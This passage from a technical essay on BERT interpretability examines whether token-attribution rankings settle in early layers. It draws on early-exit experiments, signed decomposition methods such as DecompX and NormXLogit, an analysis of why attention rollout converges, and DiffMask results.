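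The ALBERT curve on MRPC therefore shows only that harmful flips outnumber helpful ones after layer 10. BERT's small loss on MNLI is compatible with the possibility that the skipped layers would have made many harmful flips and a larger number of helpful ones.

### Stopping BERT halfway

The accuracy lost by stopping early gives a lower bound on how many labels the later layers change. If stopping early lowers accuracy by four percentage points, the skipped layers must correct the label of at least 4% of inputs, provided that the early-stopping network and the full network would be equally accurate at full depth.

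*Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares exit rules for BERT-base at roughly double speed. The paper defines speed by the number of layers run, so inputs exit at about layer 6 on average. The table shows three of the paper's tasks. In RTE, as in MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

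| Exit rule | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 12 layers) | 93.5 | 84.6 | 66.4 |
| Low entropy (DeeBERT) | 90.2 | 74.4 | 64.3 |
| Patience | 89.3 | 79.8 | 64.0 |
| He and colleagues' rule | 93.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 |

On SST-2, GlobEnc's rollout correlation is 0.74 at layer 6 and 0.77 at the end, but patience-based early exits at about that depth lower accuracy by 4.2 points. The token ranking therefore seems to settle before later layers correct the label of at least one review in 25. The two results come from different training runs, and the exit depth is an average while layer 6 is fixed, so the exact figure means little. Part of the loss may also come from weak classifiers at the intermediate layers, since *ACL* (2026) reports that a more elaborate internal classifier improves the results of BERT's intermediate layers.

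But most SST-2 labels can be predicted without the second half of the network. The exit rule from He and colleagues stops slightly earlier on average than the patience rule and loses only half a point, because it is better at selecting which inputs to stop. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT with only its first six layers, and it reached 89.6% on SST-2, compared with 92.1% for the full model. Accuracy on MNLI depends more on depth, and an entropy rule loses ten points there at about the same speed.

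On RTE, by contrast, stopping early raises the score by 2.2 points. That would be consistent with late layers making more harmful label flips than helpful ones. But RTE is also the smallest of the three datasets, with 2,500 training examples, and Zhou and colleagues warned that results on it vary a lot between runs.

He and colleagues divide bad exit decisions into premature exits, which stop on a wrong label, and delayed exits, which continue past a correct one. At four times normal speed, the existing rules that rely on class scores made premature exits at a much higher rate than delayed ones. These rates don't measure how often later layers would change the label, because they compare each exit with the true label rather than BERT's final one. An input that BERT would get wrong at every layer still counts as a premature exit.

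Their explanation for premature exits starts from how little of a vector a classifier reads. A two-class linear classifier multiplies a vector of 768 numbers by two columns of weights, so at most two directions in the vector affect its scores. He and colleagues split the vector $x$ into the part in those directions and the remainder $x^{\perp}$, which has no effect on the scores, and measure the remainder's share:

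$$\text{NSP}(x) = \frac{\lVert x^{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

They then scale this number and use it as the score of an extra "unknown" class. The model exits when the probability of that class is low enough. Two vectors that an ordinary classifier can't tell apart can now differ in how certain they appear. For example, class scores of 2.0 and −1.5 ordinarily give the positive label a probability of 0.97 regardless of the remainder. With the extra class (and a scale of 1), the unknown class gets a probability of 0.14 if the share is 0.2 and 0.23 if the share is 0.8.

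They treat the remainder as irrelevant information that makes classification harder. They did not test whether a later feed-forward block could turn content in the unread directions into content that the final head reads. That would be one way for the label to change late while the token ranking stays fixed.

The 24-layer BERT-large also makes confident early mistakes. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) tested it on QNLI, a two-class task about whether a sentence answers a question. At layer 4, the wrong class had a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of inputs. The full model's error rate on the task is 8%. If the two figures describe comparable inputs and training, at least about a third of the confidently wrong inputs must switch to the right label in later layers.

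Their own exit rule, which adjusts its threshold as inputs arrive and discounts confidence that tends to be unreliable, scored 86.6% on MNLI and 95.8% on SST-2, slightly above the full model's 86.0% and 95.2%. Bajpai and Hanawal credit such gains to overthinking. The method of He et al. lost 1.2 points on MNLI with BERT-base, so the net effect on accuracy can be positive or negative, depending on the model, the training and the rule. The net effect is usually small, but as the arithmetic above shows, that is poor evidence that few labels change.

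### Counting changed decisions directly

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) applied the final head of Laya, a 28-layer model, to its earlier layers and recorded how often the resulting decision differed from the full model's. These differences are called late flips, and counting them requires no true labels. The study used 1,221 synthetic items of the kinds Laya was trained on and 800 unfamiliar questions from public benchmarks.

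| Layers run | Changed decisions, familiar items | Changed decisions, public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 22 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 24.2% |
| 16 | 44% | 62% |

On familiar items, the last six layers change hardly any decisions, while the decision at layer 16 still differs from the final one 44% of the time. Some of these differences probably arise because the head was never trained to use layer 16's output. Even so, the table does not support the idea that this encoder's decisions are fixed in the first few layers.

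Khan and Tiwari also tested exits that depend on confidence. They chose the confidence threshold so that at most 1% of familiar decisions would change, then measured how many layers it saved. The lower rate of change they report for these exits, under 1%, therefore reflects the limit they set. On the public benchmarks, the same thresholds changed no decisions because the model almost never became confident enough to stop early. It ran 26 to 28 layers on average.

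Confidence at an intermediate layer poorly predicted which decisions would change. Khan and Tiwari measured this with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At layer 20, the top probability scored 0.64 on familiar items and 0.78 on the benchmarks.

The depth at which decisions settle also varies between encoders. Over all items, removing the top six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions but 21.4% of those of mmBERT-base, a 22-layer encoder. A layer number from one model, such as GlobEnc's layer 6, therefore can't serve as a general rule.

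Close decisions account for much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar items. In 59% of the public-benchmark questions, Laya's top option is less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, compared with 4% of familiar items. Small disturbances can change such decisions. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision changed 2.2% of the benchmark decisions, more than removing two layers did. Laya is right on only 37% of these questions, so many of its late flips there are probably switches between options it could barely separate.

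Difficulty matters similarly in a very different architecture. In *LEV*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) built classifiers on language models that run the same stack of layers several times, and trained a shared readout to work after every pass. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their 2.6-billion-parameter model rose from 63.2% after the first pass to 71.0%, 75.3% and 76.2% after the next three, with most of the gain on hard questions. Across the six test sets, the fourth pass changed this model's accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.2 points. Studies of prompted language models also report late changes in both directions. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes later layers overriding correct predictions when the prompt contains harmful context, and *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) finds that late changes also occur when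 the final answer is correct.

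## The case that signed attributions connect the tokens to the label

On the third view, the gap between the ranking and the label comes from the attribution method, not from BERT. If attributions keep their signs and extend to the class scores, adding them up gives the label.

### Size, sign and sum

Suppose the classification head is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final CLS vector plus a constant (the bias). If the CLS vector is a sum of pieces, one per input token, then the gap between the two class scores is a sum as well:

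$$y_{\text{pos}} - y_{\text{neg}} = b + \sum_k m_k, \qquad m_k = (w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}}) \cdot x_{\text{CLS} \leftarrow k}$$

Here $w_{\text{pos}}$ and $w_{\text{neg}}$ are the head's weights for the two classes, $b$ is the difference between their biases, and $m_k$ is the signed attribution of token $k$. $m_k$ is positive if the token pushes towards the positive label and negative if it pushes towards the negative label. The label is positive whenever the total is above zero.

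The table shows invented attributions for two four-token reviews, with $b = 0$. The columns order the tokens by size.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A, layer 12 | +3.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | negative |
| Review B, layer 12 | +3.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 | positive |
| Review A, layer 8 | +3.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | positive |

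At layer 12, the two reviews have the same attribution sizes in the same order, but the second-ranked token's attribution has opposite signs and the labels differ. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to these four sizes, seven produce a positive label, seven a negative one, and two a tie, so knowing only the sizes gives no better prediction of the label than guessing.

Review A's label also flips late. If we apply the head to its CLS vector at layer 8, the sum is +0.2 and the label is positive. By layer 12, the three tokens that push towards negative each push slightly harder, and together they outweigh the first, so the label is negative. The order of the tokens is the same at both layers, so Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 1.

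No token in review A changed sign either, so the signs don't determine the label, even together with the ranking. The label depends on the sum, and computing the sum requires the actual amounts and the bias. With $b = -0.5$, for instance, review A would already be negative at layer 8.

### How DecompX reaches the class scores

BERT's head and the layers below it are nonlinear, so nobody can read the pieces $x_{\text{CLS} \leftarrow k}$ directly off the network. DecompX, a method from the four-person GlobEnc team and Ehsan Aghazadeh, constructs them.

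Where GlobEnc reduces the pieces to lengths before chaining the layers, DecompX keeps the vectors. At the input, each position holds only its own token's embedding. In every later layer, the attention block moves the pieces between positions:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W^h$$

Position $i$ collects the part of every position $j$'s vector that originally came from token $k$. The matrix $W^h$ combines head $h$'s value and output projections. The weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ are the ones BERT computed for the whole input.

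The advantage over rollout is that information arriving by different routes can cancel. Suppose "meaningful" reaches CLS directly as (2, 0) and through the position of "film" as (−2, 1). These add up to (0, 1), so little of the word is left. Rollout multiplies and adds numbers that are never negative, so a second route cannot reduce the total.

The residual connections add pieces that belong to the same token, and the layer-normalisation identity from Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 paper handles the normalisation. The difficult part is the feed-forward network, which GlobEnc left out because of its activation function (GELU in BERT). Modarressi and colleagues replace the function with a straight line through the origin whose slope gives the right output for the actual input:

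$$f(x) = \theta x, \qquad \theta = \frac{f(x)}{x}$$

For example, two tokens might contribute 3 and −2 to one of the 3,072 numbers inside the network. GELU turns their total of 1 into 0.84, so the slope is 0.84. Multiplying each contribution by the slope gives 2.52 and −1.68, which add up to 0.84. The line reproduces the network's output exactly for this input but describes the function poorly elsewhere. The method requires a function that passes through the origin and never decreases. GELU decreases slightly for some negative inputs, but Modarressi and colleagues ignore this because the values there are small.

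Biases don't come from any token, but without them the attributions no longer add up to the class scores. Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias vector among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and each token's piece. If the bias is (1, 0) and the pieces are (3, 0) and (−1, 2), the absolute dot products are 3 and 1, so the first token receives three quarters of the bias and the second one quarter. They chose the dot product over the angle between the vectors because the angle doesn't depend on length, so using it could give a share to a token that contributes almost nothing, such as padding.

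The classification head is itself a small feed-forward network, so the same steps carry the pieces of CLS through it. Each token ends up with one number per class, and for every class $c$

$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

For MNLI, which has three labels, DecompX gives a separate list of attributions for each label. In one sentence pair that BERT labels as entailment, GlobEnc and ALTI give some importance to the words "or bolted". DecompX shows that these words matter for the contradiction score and hardly at all for the entailment score.

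The sign of an attribution shows only whether a token raises or lowers the score of one class. A token that adds 2 to the positive score and 3 to the negative score has a positive attribution for both classes, but it moves the label towards negative. To see which tokens favoured one label over another, one has to subtract one class's attributions from the other's.

### How much the head adds

Modarressi and colleagues tested the rankings on BERT-base by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The table gives the average fall over several masking levels, so larger values indicate better rankings. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. QNLI is the question-answering task from the early-exit experiments.

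| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc plus feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
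| DecompX without head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX beats every earlier method on all four tasks, and its top-ranked tokens alone contain most of the evidence. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest in each SST-2 sentence, accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 92.9%. It fell by 7.3 points with the next best vector-based method and by 15.6 with the best gradient method.

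Removing the head lowers DecompX's score the most on every task. On SST-2 the score falls by more than half, to slightly below GlobEnc's, so carrying whole vectors through the layers brought no benefit there without the head. On the other three tasks, the version without the head still scores 0.03 to 0.06 higher than GlobEnc with the feed-forward network.

The ablation is weaker support than it looks for the view that the head closes the gap, because it changes two things at once. Without the head there are no class scores, so Modarressi and colleagues ranked the tokens by the length of their final pieces, which also removed the signs. The worse result could come from the missing signs or from counting parts of the vector that the head doesn't use. The ablation doesn't include a version that keeps the head but ranks tokens by absolute value, which would separate the two explanations.

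Signed rankings also have an advantage in the masking test itself. In review A at layer 8, the label is positive. If masking a token is treated as subtracting its attribution, masking the two tokens with the largest attributions by magnitude removes +3.0 and −1.6 and leaves a sum of −1.2. Masking the first two in signed order, from most to least favourable, removes +3.0 and −0.2 and leaves −2.6. The signed order lowers the probability of the positive label more, although both orders come from the same four attributions. This advantage probably explains some of DecompX's lead over GlobEnc and ALTI. On SST-2, masking by DecompX's ranking reduced average accuracy to 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, as one would expect if the remaining words often favour the opposite label.

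That is fair to the older methods if the question is about the label, but it makes the table weaker evidence of which tokens BERT used most, regardless of whether they counted for or against the label.

Two groups with no connection to DecompX have tested it since. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compared eight attribution methods, including the perturbation-based LIME and KernelSHAP, which Modarressi and colleagues had excluded as inefficient and unreliable. They rescaled the masking score so that 0 corresponds to the worst possible token order and 1 to the best order that a search could find. On Yelp reviews, DecompX scored highest, with 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, but they didn't verify this.

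In the other test, from *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a relative of RoBERTa on SST-2 and measured how well six kinds of attribution picked out the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, DecompX scored 58.5 with the head and 57.5 without it, and ALTI scored 59.0. All three did better than attention weights, attention rollout and gradients on masking-type tests.

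The head therefore made almost no difference to which words the method found. It could still have greatly affected whether the method judged those words to count for or against a label, since the human annotations mark only which words are relevant. But agreement with people isn't evidence of what a model relied on, and with scores this close to chance, any difference would be hard to detect.

### A cheaper signed attribution

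*NormXLogit* is useful here because it has signs and uses the head but makes no attempt at an exact sum. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, apply the classification head to the final vector at every position, as though each were the CLS vector. (Mohammad Taher Pilehvar also worked on GlobEnc and DecompX.) They then multiply the score for the predicted class by the length of the token's embedding:

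$$a_i = \lVert x^0_i \rVert_2 \times \text{Head}(x^L_i)_{\hat{y}}$$

Here $x^0_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $x^L_i$ is the vector at its position after the last layer, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. The attribution uses the embedding's length because longer embeddings tend to belong to rarer and more informative words. The head's score gives the attribution its sign and connects it to the task.

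The next table gives the average fall in the probability of BERT's predicted label in two tests. In the first, Abbasi and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens, so a larger fall is better. In the second, they kept only those tokens, so a smaller fall is better.

| Method | SST-2, top masked | MNLI, top masked | QNLI, top masked | SST-2, top kept | MNLI, top kept | QNLI, top kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
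| Random order | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 | 0.165 | 0.221 | 0.163 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.171 | 0.381 | 0.265 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 | 0.064 | 0.157 | 0.109 |

NormXLogit finds words that the model's prediction depends on, and on MNLI it comes close to DecompX. But those words are often not enough by themselves. When only its top-ranked tokens are kept, NormXLogit does worse than a random order on MNLI and barely better on QNLI. According to Abbasi and colleagues, this is because the method picks words that matter in the context of their neighbours, which are removed when only the top-ranked words are kept.

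Another possible reason is that the final vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. GlobEnc's maps showed information from "meaningful" spread across the whole sentence by the last layer, so the head's score at the position of "film" may partly reflect "meaningful". Ordinary fine-tuning also trains the head only on vectors from the CLS position. DecompX avoids both problems by tracking each token's contribution to the CLS vector.

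NormXLogit, the simpler method, is also faster and uses less memory than DecompX. For an input of 512 tokens, NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds and DecompX took 2.36 seconds. DecompX stores a separate vector for each pairing of a position with an input token, so a graphics card with 48 GB of memory could handle only one such input at a time, compared with 750 for NormXLogit. NormXLogit also runs on other architectures. One test used Llama 2, a generative language model, fine-tuned for SST-2. The model has no mask token, so tokens were deleted instead of masked. Deleting NormXLogit's top tokens lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.341, compared with 0.256 for a random order and 0.220 for integrated gradients.

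Abbasi and colleagues also ran DecompX on a task without classes, in which BERT rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Ranking tokens by the length of DecompX's final pieces, without the head, did worse than ranking them by the length of their embeddings, which takes no account of what the network does. This fits the SST-2 ablation, although both tests left out the signs and the head together.

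### What an exact sum leaves open

DecompX's attributions add up to the class scores because Modarressi and colleagues designed each step to preserve the total, so the match isn't evidence that the individual attributions are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that a method that guarantees the sum automatically passes a test of the sum, and that passing doesn't show how the model responds to changes in its input.

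Adding up the attributions recovers the label but cannot predict it in advance, because the slopes, the attention weights and the standard deviations in the normalisation all come from a completed run of the network, which has already produced the label.

An output score can be split among the input tokens in more than one way, and different splits can give the same token opposite signs. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to generative models in the Llama and Qwen families. Like DecompX, it follows additive pieces through the network and produces attributions that sum exactly to an output score. But it splits each feed-forward neuron's output among the tokens using a softmax over their contributions, while DecompX splits it in direct proportion to them.

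For the neuron above, with contributions of 3 and −2 and an output of 0.84, the proportional rule gives the tokens 2.52 and −1.68. The softmax rule gives nearly all of the 0.84 to the first token and about +0.006 to the second. Both splits add up to 0.84, but they give the second token opposite signs. A token's final sign depends on thousands of such neurons and on what later layers do with them, so the two methods may often agree. Still, the sign depends partly on the choice of rule, which isn't determined by the network.

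The same is true of the biases. Leaving them out barely changes DecompX's masking scores, and on three of the four tasks it improves them slightly. In the MNLI example, Modarressi and colleagues found that including the biases kept the order of the words but moved the zero point, and so determined which words counted for the label and which against it. Suppose a token's attribution is +0.3 before it receives a share of the biases worth −0.5. It ends at −0.2, so its sign has changed because of numbers that are the same for every input. If every token moves by a similar amount, the ranking from most to least favourable stays the same even when signs change, and masking tests that use only the order can't detect the difference.

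Experiments can still favour one rule over another. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Hong and colleagues masked top-ranked words in factual prompts and in sentences that require the model to name the right person. The probability of the correct answer fell substantially more when the words were ranked by DePass than by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only the top words, all the methods did about equally well. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares two other families of decomposition without relying on masking, using a subject-verb agreement task with annotations of the words that should count.

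A bigger gap lies between a token's share of a score and the effect of removing the token. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −4 to a neuron. The total is −1, GELU returns −0.16, and the slope is 0.16, so DecompX attributes about −0.63 to the second token. Without that token, the neuron would receive 3 and return almost exactly 3, an increase of about 3.2. The effect of removing the token is about five times the size of its attribution, because the slope at −1 doesn't apply at 3. Removal would also change the attention weights and the normalisation, which DecompX holds fixed, and would affect every later layer.

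No way of splitting the output among the features can fully solve this problem. Edin and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so attributions that match the effect of single removals must both be 0. Removing both changes the output by 1, so attributions that match the total effect must add up to 1, which two zeros cannot do.

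Modarressi and colleagues use a similar case, "The movie was great and amusing", to criticise tests that remove one word at a time. Removing either word leaves the sentiment unchanged, so such a test would make both look unimportant. The objection is fair, but it also limits what their own attributions can mean. If "great" and "amusing" each receive half of the positive score, a reader may conclude that deleting one would halve the score, when the score might barely change.

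Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution methods which are both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds once the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output, and linear, roughly, if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. DecompX is complete, but the theorem may not cover it, because its rules depend on the internal layers of one particular network and it isn't obvious that it is linear in this sense. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what one wants to know about the model. They found that, for a well-defined question, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than a complex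 attribution method.

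## Whether the early plateau comes from the model or from the way it is measured

The claim that BERT's token ranking settles early rests mainly on one curve, which rises steeply until about layer 6 and then stays nearly flat. Each point is the correlation between one layer's rollout ranking and a gradient-based ranking for the whole network. The correlation measure, the rollout method and the gradient-based reference ranking could each make the ranking look more settled than it is.

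### A flat curve and a changing ranking

Two rankings can be equally close to a reference and still differ from each other. If the reference order of four tokens is 1-2-3-4, the orders 2-1-3-4 and 1-2-4-3 both have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with it. Their correlation with each other is 0.6, and they put different tokens first. If BERT ranked the tokens in the first order at layer 6 and the second at layer 12, the curve would be flat even though the top token had changed.

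At the level of GlobEnc's plateau, the ranking could change much more without shifting the curve. Spearman's coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two lists of ranks, after subtracting the mean from each list. Correlations of 0.74 at layer 6 and 0.77 at layer 12 therefore put the two rankings about 42 and 40 degrees from the reference. The two rankings could be almost identical, or they could lie on opposite sides of the reference, 82 degrees apart, with a correlation of only about 0.14 with each other. The correlations with the reference are also averages over sentences, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12, so the ranking could move towards the reference in some sentences and away from it in others while the average stayed the same.

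It would be odd, though, if the rankings kept changing for six layers but always stayed the same distance from the reference. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring layers have similar rankings, as one would expect from the residual connections. One could check this by correlating the layer 6 ranking with the layer 12 ranking and counting how often the top token changes.

### Rollout averages

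So the rollout ranking is probably stable in the later layers, but rollout tends to produce stable rankings whatever the network does. The derivation below is original analysis, not from the GlobEnc paper, and uses only rollout's recursion.

Let $r^{\ell}_j$ be the row of the rollout matrix for position $j$ after layer $\ell$, which lists how much each input token has contributed to that position. Rollout calculates the new CLS row from the previous layer's rows:

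$$r^{\ell}_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_j A^{\ell}_{\text{CLS},j}\; r^{\ell-1}_j, \qquad A^{\ell}_{\text{CLS},j} \ge 0$$

Suppose the previous rows are all proportional to one list $v$, so that $r^{\ell-1}_j = c_j v$ with every $c_j$ positive. Then

$$r^{\ell}_{\text{CLS}} = \Big(\sum_j A^{\ell}_{\text{CLS},j}\, c_j\Big)\, v$$

The new CLS row is again a multiple of $v$, as is every other new row, so all rows stay proportional in all later layers. The token ranking in those layers is therefore the ranking in $v$, whatever values the later matrices contain.

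A weaker condition is enough to fix the order of two particular tokens $p$ and $q$. The gap between them in the new row is

$$r^{\ell}_{\text{CLS},p} - r^{\ell}_{\text{CLS},q} = \sum_j A^{\ell}_{\text{CLS},j}\,\big(r^{\ell-1}_{j,p} - r^{\ell-1}_{j,q}\big)$$

If $p$ ranks above $q$ at every position, each bracket is positive. The weights are nonnegative and not all zero, so the sum is positive too. Therefore, once two tokens are in the same order at every position, no later layer can reverse that order.

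For example, take these invented rollout attributions to two words of the running example:

| Position | "meaningful" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "meaningful" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "film" | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Under rollout, even if CLS takes everything in the next layer from the position of "film", it gets 0.45 from "meaningful" and 0.40 from "film", so "meaningful" stays ahead. In the real network, a later layer can cancel most of what "meaningful" contributed earlier, but rollout can't represent that cancellation.

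How much this matters for GlobEnc depends on how similar the rows are by layer 6. Ferrando and colleagues observed that the rows of plain attention rollout become nearly identical in deeper models. Modarressi and colleagues note that in their full maps for the last layer, other tokens focus on the sentiment words, as CLS does. This nearly meets the condition for the token order to stay fixed, at least between the sentiment words and the rest. But that observation is from layer 12, and the curve is already flat by layer 6.

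A rough calculation suggests that the rows still differ at that depth. If every position in an eight-token review takes 19% of its content from the other tokens at each layer (Kobayashi and colleagues' average for BERT) and draws equally on all of them, then after six layers a position would still have 33% of its attribution on its own word and 10% on each of the others. After twelve layers the figures would be 17% and 12%. With complete convergence, every word would have 12.5%. Real attention is far from even, so these numbers only roughly indicate how fast the rows converge.

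The published correlations contain some signs of the effect. If the layer matrices leave out the residual connection, positions keep less of their own content and the rows should converge faster. The rollout correlation for that variant on SST-2 is 0.44 at both layer 6 and layer 12. With the residual connection but no layer normalisation, it rises from 0.70 to 0.73. That 0.03 difference is weak evidence. The curve for raw attention weights is stronger evidence. It also flattens, although its final ranking is almost unrelated to the gradients, so a curve can evidently flatten even when the method hasn't found the tokens that matter.

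Without the multiplication, the figures change more in the later layers. GlobEnc's single-layer maps rise from 0.29 to 0.41 between layers 6 and 12, four times the change in the rollout figures. The two aren't strictly comparable, because a single-layer map ranks positions rather than input words.

There are good replies to this objection. Averaging can explain why a curve levels off, but not why GlobEnc's does so at a correlation as high as 0.77. The rows become alike only because BERT's layers mix the tokens, so their convergence partly reflects the model. Rollout doesn't force a plateau by layer 6, since the curve for attention weights with a measured residual keeps rising, though Modarressi and colleagues regard that rise as artificial. Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow levelled off early without multiplying any matrices, although it too cannot represent cancellation.

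The steep part of the curve is therefore better evidence about BERT than the flat part. To test the flat part, one could keep the first six matrices for each sentence and replace the last six with those from another sentence of the same length. If the curve stayed about as flat, the flat part would be weak evidence of what BERT does in its later layers.

### The gradient for the true class

Modarressi and colleagues' reference ranking also has a problem, because it uses the gradient of the score for the true class, which isn't always the class that BERT chose. If BERT labels a contradictory sentence pair as neutral, the reference ranks the words by their influence on the contradiction score instead of their influence on the label that BERT gave.

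With two classes, it may make little difference which class's gradient is used. The probabilities of positive and negative sum to one, so their gradients are exact opposites with equal lengths, and ranking tokens by gradient length gives the same order for both. GlobEnc uses raw scores, whose gradients need not be exact opposites, though fine-tuning often pushes the two scores in opposite directions. MNLI has three labels and no comparable symmetry. The reference ranking also ignores sign, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that support a label from tokens that count against it.

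This flaw can't create the plateau, because the reference is the same at every layer. It also doesn't affect many inputs. Going by the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' BERT models, the true and predicted classes differ on about 8% of SST-2 sentences and 15% of MNLI pairs.

Those few inputs matter a great deal for GlobEnc's warning, however, because every harmful flip is among the misclassified inputs. Yet these inputs have little effect on the average correlation. Suppose BERT misclassifies 80 of 1,000 reviews, and the correlation on those 80 drops from 0.7 at layer 6 to 0.3 at layer 12. The overall average would fall by 0.032, and a small improvement on the other 920 would cancel it. Modarressi and colleagues show maps for some misclassified reviews, but they average the correlations over right and wrong predictions together. Separate curves for the two groups, with the predicted class as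 the reference, would be more informative.

### Which words a model can drop early

Other ways of examining layers support the idea that rankings settle early for words the model can ignore, but the support is weaker for words with competing effects on the label.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, look for the input tokens that a model could do without, given only what it has computed up to a certain layer. Their method, DiffMask, attaches a small classifier to each layer. The classifier reads the vectors there and votes to keep (1) or drop (0) each input token. A token survives to layer $\ell$ only if every vote so far is to keep it:

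$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$$

DiffMask then replaces the dropped tokens with a learned neutral vector and reruns the whole model. The classifiers are trained to drop as many tokens as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

De Cao and colleagues show how the easier approach of searching for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the output can mislead. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to reproduce the answer "yes", so the search keeps one digit and discards the rest. But the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. DiffMask keeps every digit at the embedding layer and only the 8s and 1s after the next layer, which matches how the network works.

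On a 12-layer BERT for sentiment, DiffMask could drop determiners, pronouns and punctuation from the input entirely, but had to keep adjectives and nouns. Strongly positive and negative words were kept through more layers than neutral ones. In one example, the classifiers at the bottom layers already dropped the punctuation and both special tokens. Masking 46% of the input tokens only changed the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 37.9% to 38.3%. The low score means this classifier was much less accurate than the SST-2 models.

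These results are consistent with the ranking settling early, at least in its lower part. But DiffMask also has a one-way rule. Because its votes multiply, a token that one layer drops can't return at a later one, so the method could never reveal a word that becomes important late.

A second version of DiffMask avoids that rule by masking the vectors inside a layer and recomputing everything above it. In this version, the vectors of the special tokens matter most, although the same tokens are not needed as inputs. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the separator to collect information from the sentence, and they find that it is still doing so in layer 12. The ranking could still be fixed, since the amounts collected can grow while the order stays the same. But the finding counts against the view that the later layers only process what CLS took in during the first few.

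### Competing words take longer

The clearest late decisions come from question answering, where the model picks a span of text instead of a class. De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT. One question asks where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage names a university, a practice facility and two hotels, and the correct answer is Stanford University. DiffMask could drop "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the team stayed, only after using the vectors of 13 to 16 layers. On average across the dataset, it could drop conjunctions and prepositions by the first layer, but proper nouns only after the fourteenth. When the model answered wrongly, DiffMask still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time.

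A rank correlation could easily miss this pattern. In a passage of 100 tokens, reversing the order of the top ten gives a ranking that still correlates with the original at 0.998. GlobEnc's SST-2 sentences are much shorter, so the effect is weaker, but even in a sentence of 20 tokens, reversing the top five leaves the correlation at 0.97. The correlation can therefore plateau once a model has separated the plausible candidates from the other tokens, well before it has chosen among the candidates.

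A sentence-pair example in Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, also has a word that emerges late. They measure how much of each vector BERT needs by replacing part of it with noise after a chosen layer:

$$T = \mu \odot X + (1-\mu) \odot \epsilon$$

$X$ contains the layer's vectors, $\epsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance, and $\mu$ sets how much of each number gets through. For every input, an optimiser looks for the $\mu$ that lets through as little information as possible while BERT still predicts the label. A position's attribution is the amount of information that gets through there.

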